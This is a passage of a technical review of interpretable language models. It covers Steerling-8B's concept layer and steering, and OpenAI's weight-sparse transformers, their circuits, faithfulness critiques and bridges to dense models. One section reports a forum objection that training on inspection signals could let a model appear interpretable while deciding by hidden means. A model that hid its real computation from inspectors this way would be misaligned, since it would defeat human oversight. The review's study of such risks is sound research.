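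The third loss trains the discovered concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the labelled concepts, which keeps the residual small. The fourth penalises linear correlation between the known and discovered parts so that they do not encode the same information.

Training on these losses alone would still encourage leakage into the known scores. During the main training run, the researchers therefore replaced the model's own known scores with the labels, always at first and half the time later. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, they reduced the share of replacements to zero early. Token prediction did not suffer, but the match between concept vectors and concept names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7. This is direct evidence that the vectors drift from their names unless training ties them to the labels. Steerling has no labels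 when in use, so it gradually switched to its own scores during mid-training, the last 150 billion tokens of its training.

### Tracing an output to the prompt and the training data

The concept sum starts from h and does not show which words of the prompt produced h. To find these words, Steerling uses a post-hoc method called integrated gradients. The method replaces the vector of a prompt token with the vector of the marker for a hidden token, moves back to the original in small steps and adds up how strongly the logit responds at each step. Most language models have no input that means "no information here", but hidden tokens appeared throughout Steerling's training. This is an advantage over blanking out words in an ordinary model. Only the two ends of the path occurred in training, not the mixtures in between, so Guide Labs goes too far in describing the whole path as states from training.

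Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, apply the same method to a concept's score instead of a logit. This gives a chain from prompt tokens to concepts to output tokens. The link from concepts to output tokens is exact, but the link from prompt tokens to concepts is an estimate. As with the maps for prototypes, the chain gives more detail about how the prompt affects the output but does not make the overall explanation more faithful.

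To find related training data, the system averages the states of a passage Steerling has generated, converts the average into the annotator's format and looks up the most similar of the 11 billion training passages. The February announcement described the retrieved passages as the training data that drove the output. The June report more accurately claims only that they are similar, since nobody has tested whether training the model without them would change the output.

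### Steering by adding or removing a concept

Users can also strengthen or suppress a concept while the model generates text. To strengthen a concept, the system adds its vector to the transformer's internal states at positions whose tokens are still hidden, from a chosen layer onwards. To suppress it, the system subtracts the vector and also lowers the logits of the tokens that the concept makes more likely. When the researchers instead subtracted a publishing concept's contribution from every logit, unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoint" became more likely, because the concept had been lowering their logits.

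In an example from *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), the prompt "Things to know before you start" produced instructions for installing a computer game. Adding a concept makes the same prompt produce text on another subject. Across 100 concepts and 20 prompts, steering raised the average score for expressing the concept from 0.015 to 0.783, but the score for text quality fell by 16 per cent. *Alignment Without Retraining* (Guide Labs, 2026) proposes using the same technique for safety, by finding the concepts behind a harmful output, such as instructions for an explosive device, and suppressing them without retraining.

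The June report adds a comparison with ordinary prompting, in which the prompt begins with the concept's name and description. Mistral scored the results for 72 concepts on scales from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean in the last column is low if either score is low.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-training, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Before mid-training, concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
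| Before mid-training, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Before mid-training, steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting but damaged the text, and prompting did better overall. About a third of the concepts stayed inactive no matter how strongly the researchers added their vectors. Guide Labs explains that training had not included such additions.

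The researchers therefore included four short steering phases in mid-training. In these phases, they added concept vectors and trained the model to raise the concept's own score and favour words typical of the concept. In a smaller comparison with and without these phases, the phases raised quality from 0.989 to 1.139 but the concept score only from 1.208 to 1.244, so ordinary mid-training probably caused most of the rise in the concept score. Even the final model's 1.148 is no better than prompting achieved on the earlier model. The argument for steering therefore depends on situations where a prompt is unsuitable, for instance because users can override it.

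### What the concept layer costs

To measure how a concept layer affects loss, Guide Labs trained four families of models: left-to-right models and diffusion models, each with and without the layer. The transformers had between 9 million and 5.7 billion parameters. For several compute budgets, the researchers estimated the lowest loss each family could reach, then fitted a curve to the results. They conclude that the concept layer adds a small penalty that stays constant over three orders of magnitude of compute.

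The published figures support a weaker conclusion. The largest compute budget was 17 times the smallest for the opaque families and 31 times for the concept families. The range reaches three orders of magnitude only if Steerling itself is included, and Steerling has no opaque counterpart of the same size and training. The slopes also differ slightly. Ten times more compute lowered the best loss of the diffusion models by about 11 per cent without the concept layer and 15 per cent with it, so the penalty shrank as models grew. This is partly because the concept library has a fixed size and takes up a larger share of a small model. The concept layer holds about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model and 4 per cent in Steerling. These trends are encouraging, but they do not measure the penalty at 8 billion parameters.

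The small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well. The forecast was 2.61 and the actual loss was 2.72, so the model gives the correct token about 10 per cent less probability than expected, on a geometric average. A simpler extrapolation gave 2.25, an error about four times as large.

Comparisons with other models of similar size also reflect differences in data and training method. The last column below is calculated from the individual scores, excluding the two mathematics tests.

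| Model | Compute, relative to Steerling | Average of seven tests (%) | Average of the five others (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 64.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 64.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 66.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | 70.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 71.1 |

Steerling is ahead of LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but 10 points behind LLaDA, another diffusion model, so Guide Labs's statement that it is ahead of the models with comparable budgets is only partly true. Its lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes mostly from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where Steerling scored 44.4 per cent and they scored 13.1 and 17.4. Steerling scored only 14.0 before mid-training, which added a lot of mathematical text. Its average on the five other tests is the lowest of the seven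 models. Some of the shortfall must be due to its smaller compute budget, so the table cannot show how much the concept layer lowers its scores. The other models date from 2023 to 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

### The four interpretability measures

The report tracks four measures of interpretability and forecasts Steerling's values from the smaller models:

| Measure | What it compares | Better | Forecast | Steerling-8B |
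|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Known scores and the annotator's labels | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Known and discovered parts | Lower | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | Concepts and residual, as parts of the logit | Higher | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (1–5) | A concept's name and the tokens its vector favours | Higher | 3.87 | 3.77 |

All four improved with compute among the smaller models, though with considerable scatter. Guide Labs concludes that models become easier to understand as they grow. Steerling's own training run was less regular. Concept loss fell early and then rose slowly, alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined, and independence loss rose sharply in the last third. Mid-training reversed part of this deterioration.

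A low concept loss is also easy to achieve, because nearly all of the 33,732 concepts are absent from any one passage. If a passage has ten concepts, a model that gave every concept the same probability of 10 in 33,732 would have an average loss of about 0.0027 per concept, not far above Steerling's 0.002. The AUC of 96.2 per cent in the February announcement is better evidence that the model detects its concepts. But both figures measure agreement with an automatic annotator, not with people.

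Concept contribution is the most important of the four, because it measures how much of the prediction the explanation covers:

$$\frac{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y|}{|\hat{k}\cdot W_y| + |\hat{u}\cdot W_y| + |\varepsilon\cdot W_y|}$$

For "deposit" in the earlier example, the concept contribution is (2.85 + 1.20)/4.90 = 0.83. Steerling's average is 0.876, which leaves about 12 per cent to the residual. The formula can overstate the role of concepts because it ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5, the discovered ones subtract 4 and the residual adds 0.5, the concept contribution is 95 per cent, although the residual supplies a third of the final 1.5.

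The 0.876 also combines known and discovered concepts, and Guide Labs gives no separate figures. Only the known concepts have names chosen in advance. The discovered concepts are three times as numerous and are trained to represent everything the labels omit, which probably includes much of grammar and word order, since the labels are mostly topics. The named share of a typical prediction could therefore be far below 87.6 per cent. A person can inspect each discovered concept separately and try to name it, which is better than having an undivided side channel, but until someone does so, the concept explains no more than an unlabelled number.

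The residual is a full side channel, which the designers added for accuracy. The 2025 version by Ismail and colleagues had none. In the June report, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was tested on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible of four continuations. Training without a residual lowered the score from about 36 to 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Guide Labs reports that removing the residual from the finished Steerling had only a small effect on several benchmarks. Training had randomly suppressed parts of the residual, so the model had learned to work with less of it.

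### An exact sum over an opaque state

Under the technical report's definition of "inherently interpretable", the components of an explanation must take part in the computation, predict the effect of changing them, have accurate descriptions, and cover a stated share of the output. Any change used to test them must also resemble something in training. Guide Labs says it does not claim that a person can understand the entire model.

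Even so, the design satisfies the first condition in a weaker sense than it seems. The residual is defined as h minus the two concept parts, so adding all three together gives h, as the report confirms in an appendix. The output layer therefore receives the same state that the transformer produced, and deleting the concept layer from the finished model would not change its predictions. Any state can be split in this way with any list of vectors, just as any function can take the form of a SENN. A user who sets a concept's score to zero also has to keep the residual at its old value, because a recomputed residual would cancel the change.

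Steerling differs from a post-hoc analysis in its training. The losses, the substituted labels and the random suppression of the residual all push the transformer towards states that the concept vectors can describe. Nothing in an ordinary model's training does this. But nearly all the computation still happens in 32 opaque layers, before the concept scores are produced. The sum shows that landlord law added 2.25 to "deposit", but no part of the model shows in readable form why the score for landlord law was 0.9.

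### Whether the labels are true

In *Steerling-8B*, a forum post on the release, the LessWrong user simulus objected to the training on concept labels as an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the signals that people use to inspect it. The worry is that the model learns to produce the right signals while making its decisions by other means, so that it looks interpretable even though the concepts have no causal effect on them.

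The objection is too strong when applied to the last step. The concepts carry most of the logit, and removing one while holding the residual fixed changes the result by a known amount. It is harder to tell whether a concept's score means what its name suggests. Guide Labs acknowledges this problem with the example of a "sports" score that also carries information about gender. The score's contribution to the logit would still be exact, but "sports" would describe only part of what the score represents.

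Concept alignment is the most direct evidence on this question. Mistral rated how well the tokens favoured by each concept's vector fit the concept's name. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. No loss in the main training run rewarded this match, so it is evidence that the vectors acquired roughly the intended meaning. One of the steering losses rewards something similar, but the average was already 3.73 before that stage. However, a rating between 3 and 4 means that some of the favoured tokens are irrelevant, and the ratings came from the same model that named the concepts.

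The steering results are harder to interpret. Before mid-training, adding a concept's vector often produced text about that concept, which supports the labels. But for about a third of the concepts, the model did not detect the concept when its vector was added, so detecting a concept and expressing it were partly separate in the model. The later training taught the model to connect the two, so good steering in the finished model is weaker evidence about how it uses its concepts without steering.

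None of these tests measures leakage. Alignment shows which tokens a concept promotes, and the AUC shows how well its score matches the labels, but a score can do well on both tests and still carry hidden information in its exact value. Steerling has the same kind of graded scores as the plain bottleneck model that leaked on PartImageNet, and hundreds of times as many. The comparison that exposed that leakage would also work for text. One predictor would learn to predict the hidden token from the true concept labels and another from Steerling's known scores, and leakage would show in how much better the second one does.

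## OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers and their bridges to dense models

Steerling-8B's concept scores come from opaque layers. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to make the layers readable. They trained transformers in which almost every weight is zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then picked a simple task, isolated the small part of the network that performs it, called a circuit, and worked out what each piece of the circuit represents, without having chosen any concepts beforehand.

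### Training with almost every weight at zero

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each position in the list is a channel. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks process each token separately. Every block reads from the channels and adds its results back to them.

In an ordinary, dense transformer, a neuron reads from thousands of channels and tends to respond to many unrelated things. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a dense network approximates a much larger sparse one by using the same neurons for several concepts. If each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, the network has less opportunity to spread a concept over many channels.

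After every training step, OpenAI's method keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. For example, if two weights are kept, a matrix with the weights (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7, 0.2, 0.3) becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7, 0, 0). A zeroed weight can return if a later step makes its absolute value larger than that of one of the kept weights. The network starts dense, and the number of weights kept usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

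The models also keep only the largest quarter of the activations at each point. The sparsity limit does not apply to a full table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. This table is easy to interpret, and with it the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

### Isolating a circuit

Gao and colleagues trained the models on Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. They wrote 20 test tasks in which the model chooses between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double closing quotation mark.

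They treat the network as a graph. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. To find the circuit for a task, they give each node i an adjustable number τᵢ and keep the node only if τᵢ is positive. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts these numbers to minimise

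$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{number of nodes kept}$$

Deleting a node fixes its output at its average value over the training text, rather than at zero, a method called mean ablation. The researchers search for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the correct token. They then rescale the circuit's final scores to improve its calibration, but say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

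This procedure tests whether the circuit is sufficient, because everything outside it no longer responds to the input. To test whether the circuit is necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated its nodes and left the rest of the network intact. The model then performed very badly on the tasks.

### The circuit that closes quotation marks

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and likewise for single marks. The published circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

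| Stage | Nodes | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Reads from the token's embedding | 2 | One channel marks an opening double quote, the other an opening single quote |
| Neurons in the first MLP block | 2 | Combine these two signals |
| Writes to the residual stream | 2 | Channel 985 is positive for either quote; channel 460 is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one |
| Reads by an attention head in layer 10 | 2 | Pick up channels 985 and 460 |
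| Query, key and value | 3 | Find the opening quote and copy its type |
| Write by the attention head | 1 | Favours one of the two closing quotes |

Six of the edges pass through the two neurons. The other three connect channel 985 to the key, channel 460 to the value, and the value to the final write.

An attention head compares a query from the current token with a key from each token so far. It turns the products into shares that sum to 1 and uses them to average the tokens' values. Suppose the text so far is an opening single quote followed by "hello" and "world", and the query is always 5. With invented activations, the head computes:

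| Token | Key (any quote?) | Query × key | Share of attention | Value (which quote?) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening single quote | 1 | 5 | 0.987 | −1 | −0.987 |
| hello | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| world | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |

The total is about −0.99, and a negative total favours the single closing quote. If the opening quote were double, only the value would change, to +1, and the total would favour the double closing quote. A person can follow this calculation from the opening token to the answer.

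The constant query is a simplification, because the query varies somewhat outside this task. Fixing it raised the loss over all the training text by 0.000026 per token, about a sixth of the increase from removing the query altogether. The final write has a consistent meaning outside this task too. In ordinary code, it is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues say they picked this node as a good example and that not all nodes are so consistent.

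The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges of its two neurons, query-key channel, and value channel. The remaining edges may serve other purposes, so the circuit explains only what these parts do in one task.

### A circuit that predicts the model's mistakes

The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, spending about a day on each. One circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In this circuit, one attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and another tests whether the average exceeds a threshold.

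This algorithm should fail on long lists. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.07. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one open bracket has an average of 0.05 and a nested list with two has 0.10, so the threshold separates them. After 100 tokens, the nested list's average is only 0.02, and the model should treat it as flat. Gao and colleagues found that the complete model does make this mistake, as do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in an earlier comment can also make the sparse model close a flat list twice. Correct predictions about new inputs are stronger evidence for an explanation than success on the examples used to find it.

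The bracket circuit is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the simplified description omits 59 other nodes with 1,217 more edges. The researchers also removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. They only partly explain the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

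### Circuit size, ability and cost

Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with equal loss on the training text. Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Adding weights while keeping the number of non-zero ones fixed improves both, because the connections can go in more places. Longer training improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

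Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in both training and use, as dense models of comparable ability. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, and scattered non-zero weights do not fit into such blocks. On an Nvidia H100, the units that multiply dense blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect better software to help, but they believe sparse models can never become as efficient as dense ones and are unlikely to reach the frontier.

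OpenAI's researchers also could not keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A survey published a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still lists both the size limit and the cost as unsolved.

Making activations sparse instead of weights may take less compute. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories with 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most 8 are active for any token. A language model described each of 100 neurons, then used the descriptions to guess which new texts would activate them. Its guesses were right 86.6 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for neurons in a dense model with the same loss. In 14 of 15 further examples, a circuit of at most 50 neurons preserved at least 95 per cent of the probability of the model's prediction, and the median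 circuit had 12 neurons. These circuits are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, since each explains the prediction for a single prompt and its size counts only MLP neurons.

### Whether the circuits are faithful

*Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiments on simple English stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks. On the third, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested they did not match what the full models compute.

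One test used a task that the model had no reason to learn. The correct next word was "is" after a sentence that began with a male name, and "when" after one that began with a female name. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". Deleting nodes can therefore create a behaviour that the model did not already have.

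Pruning also changed what some nodes did. In one circuit, a node detected questions after pruning but not in the full model. In another, an attention head that normally attends to the earlier name spread its attention evenly over all tokens, because pruning had deleted its queries and keys. The circuit still worked because the head's remaining value nodes responded almost only to names.

The clearest failure was on new inputs. Given a prompt such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", the model has to continue with "him", which refers to the first name. Drori ran the search only on prompts whose two names had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model cannot rely on this shortcut, because it gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent even when both names had the same gender. Yet many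 of the 77 search runs that reached the target loss found a circuit that almost always failed on same-gender prompts.

Drori blames the search, not sparse training itself. The criticism also applies less directly to OpenAI's circuits, because Drori set deleted nodes to zero instead of to their average values. This gave smaller circuits but, as Drori acknowledges, possibly less faithful ones. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's necessity test shows that the nodes in a circuit are important, but it cannot show whether an important node is missing. The bracket circuit has better support because it predicted errors in the complete model.

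Gao and colleagues say their circuits fall short of a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in which replacing an irrelevant node's value with any value it takes on other inputs should make no difference. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher suggests ablating random or deliberately unfavourable subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, which would stop the search from exploiting deletions that happen to cancel out.

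A circuit that passes such tests may still not be the only one. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Circuits from the dense version and from a version with 75 per cent of its weights at zero shared few connections, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. They seemed to share most of their attention heads, but this overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked heads at random. The sparse version had a much larger share of nonzero weights than OpenAI's models, so the result is mainly a warning against assuming that a task has only one circuit.

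### Describing single weights in words

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoid choosing a task. They ask whether a short description can say when a single weight matters, across all the text a model handles. For each sampled weight in the MLP blocks, their method works as follows:

1. It sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most.
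2. It shows these places to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".
3. It tests each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it does not.

Let L₀ be the normal loss and L∅ the loss without the weight. If restoring the weight only where rule f applies gives a loss of L_f, then

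$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

The inverse is the recovery from restoring the weight only where the rule does not apply. The rule's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. For example, removing a weight might raise the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. If restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, and restoring it only elsewhere lowers the loss to 2.3408, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2, so the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

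The table shows the percentage of sampled non-zero weights that passed. The last column is the strictest, because a weight's average score over ten new samples of text had to pass reliably.

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
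| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. On the strictest test, the sparse model had about six times as many interpretable weights as the dense one. The paper's abstract gives a range of 12 to 31 per cent for sparse models, which matches none of the columns in the table. The conference abstract, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026), reports 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for dense ones, in line with the single new sample.

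Even in OpenAI's model, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights failed the strictest test. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim add that the great majority of all parameters have an explanation if zeros are counted, but a zero does nothing, so it needs no explanation. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, although sparse models scored higher with all four language models the researchers tried.

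Some failures may reflect the limits of the rules. For example, one weight in the quotation circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, but 0.83 when they could refer back as far as eight tokens. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight contributes to the computation.

### Bridges to an existing dense model

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They train a sparse model alongside a set of bridges, one before each attention and MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder f, which translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's, and a decoder g, which translates back. Both apply a linear map, and the encoder then keeps only the largest values of the result.

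Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training uses three bridge losses. The first makes the translations accurate. With hᵈ and hˢ for the residual streams of the dense and sparse models before block i, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \sum_i \text{NMSE}\bigl(f_i(h_i^{d}),\,h_i^{s}\bigr) + \text{NMSE}\bigl(g_i(h_i^{s}),\,h_i^{d}\bigr)$$

where NMSE is the squared error relative to the size of the target. The other two losses run the models in combination. One starts in the dense model, crosses a bridge at block i and finishes in the sparse model, and the other goes in the opposite direction:

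$$\mathcal{L}_{d\to s} = \sum_i \text{KL}\bigl(y^{d},\,S_i(f_i(h_i^{d}))\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{s\to d} = \sum_i \text{KL}\bigl(y^{d},\,D_i(g_i(h_i^{s}))\bigr)$$

Here Sᵢ and Dᵢ are the remaining blocks of the sparse and dense models, yᵈ is the dense model's prediction, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Ideally, any mixture of blocks from the two models would give the same prediction. Two four-layer models with eight blocks each allow 2⁸ = 256 mixtures, so training covers only those that switch models once.

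A bridge can then carry a change from the readable model to the opaque one. The researchers choose a channel in the sparse model, such as one that records the type of quotation mark, and measure its value a on the actual prompt and a′ on the same prompt with the other mark. The change to the dense model at each token is

$$\Delta h^{d} = \alpha\,r\,(a' - a)\,g_k$$

where g_k is the decoder's list of weights for that channel, r corrects for the two models' different scales, and α sets the strength from 0 to 1. If the channel is +2 for a double quote and −2 for a single one, the difference is −4. With decoder weights (0.3, −0.1), r = 1 and α = 0.5, the two dense values change by −0.6 and +0.2. In the dense model, neither value needs to have a meaning of its own.

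Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model. In the first test, the model received a double-quoted string, and changing the quote channel steeply raised its probability of closing the string with a single quote. In the second, the code ended in "return True", which should be followed by a new line. Changing a channel that marks lines beginning with words such as "while" made the model more likely to write a colon instead, but the effect was weaker.

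The researchers call these results preliminary. They cover two hand-picked channels, one small dense model and two tasks with two possible answers each. They show that the translated changes affect the dense model as expected, but not that the dense model closes quotes with a similar circuit. Rudin's objection to stand-ins applies to a bridged model, although it has to match the original's internal state before every block as well as its predictions. The researchers suggest training bridged models on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal, which would take fewer resources than explaining a whole frontier model.

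### Making an existing model sparse

Other researchers rewrite the dense model instead of training a second one. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with the product of two sparse matrices, then briefly retrained the non-zero values. The result had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for a sparse model that they trained from scratch with the same number of non-zero weights, 26.77 million. The rewriting used 20.6 million tokens, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion.

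The circuits from the rewritten model passed the necessity test on all four tasks. On two of them, ablating the circuits of the model trained from scratch had almost no harmful effect. This is weak evidence against OpenAI's method, because Yan and colleagues set only about 68 per cent of the weights to zero and did not limit activations, whereas OpenAI's sparsest models have 99.9 per cent of their weights at zero.

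Deleting small weights from a finished network does not have the same benefit. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that it made the circuits of vision transformers larger. Retraining a model to use sparser attention can simplify it, but also changes how it works. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), the new circuits shared only about 40 to 50 per cent of their structure with the original GPT-2's. The paper presents this reorganisation as the purpose of the method, but as a result the simpler circuits explain the retrained model better than they explain the original.
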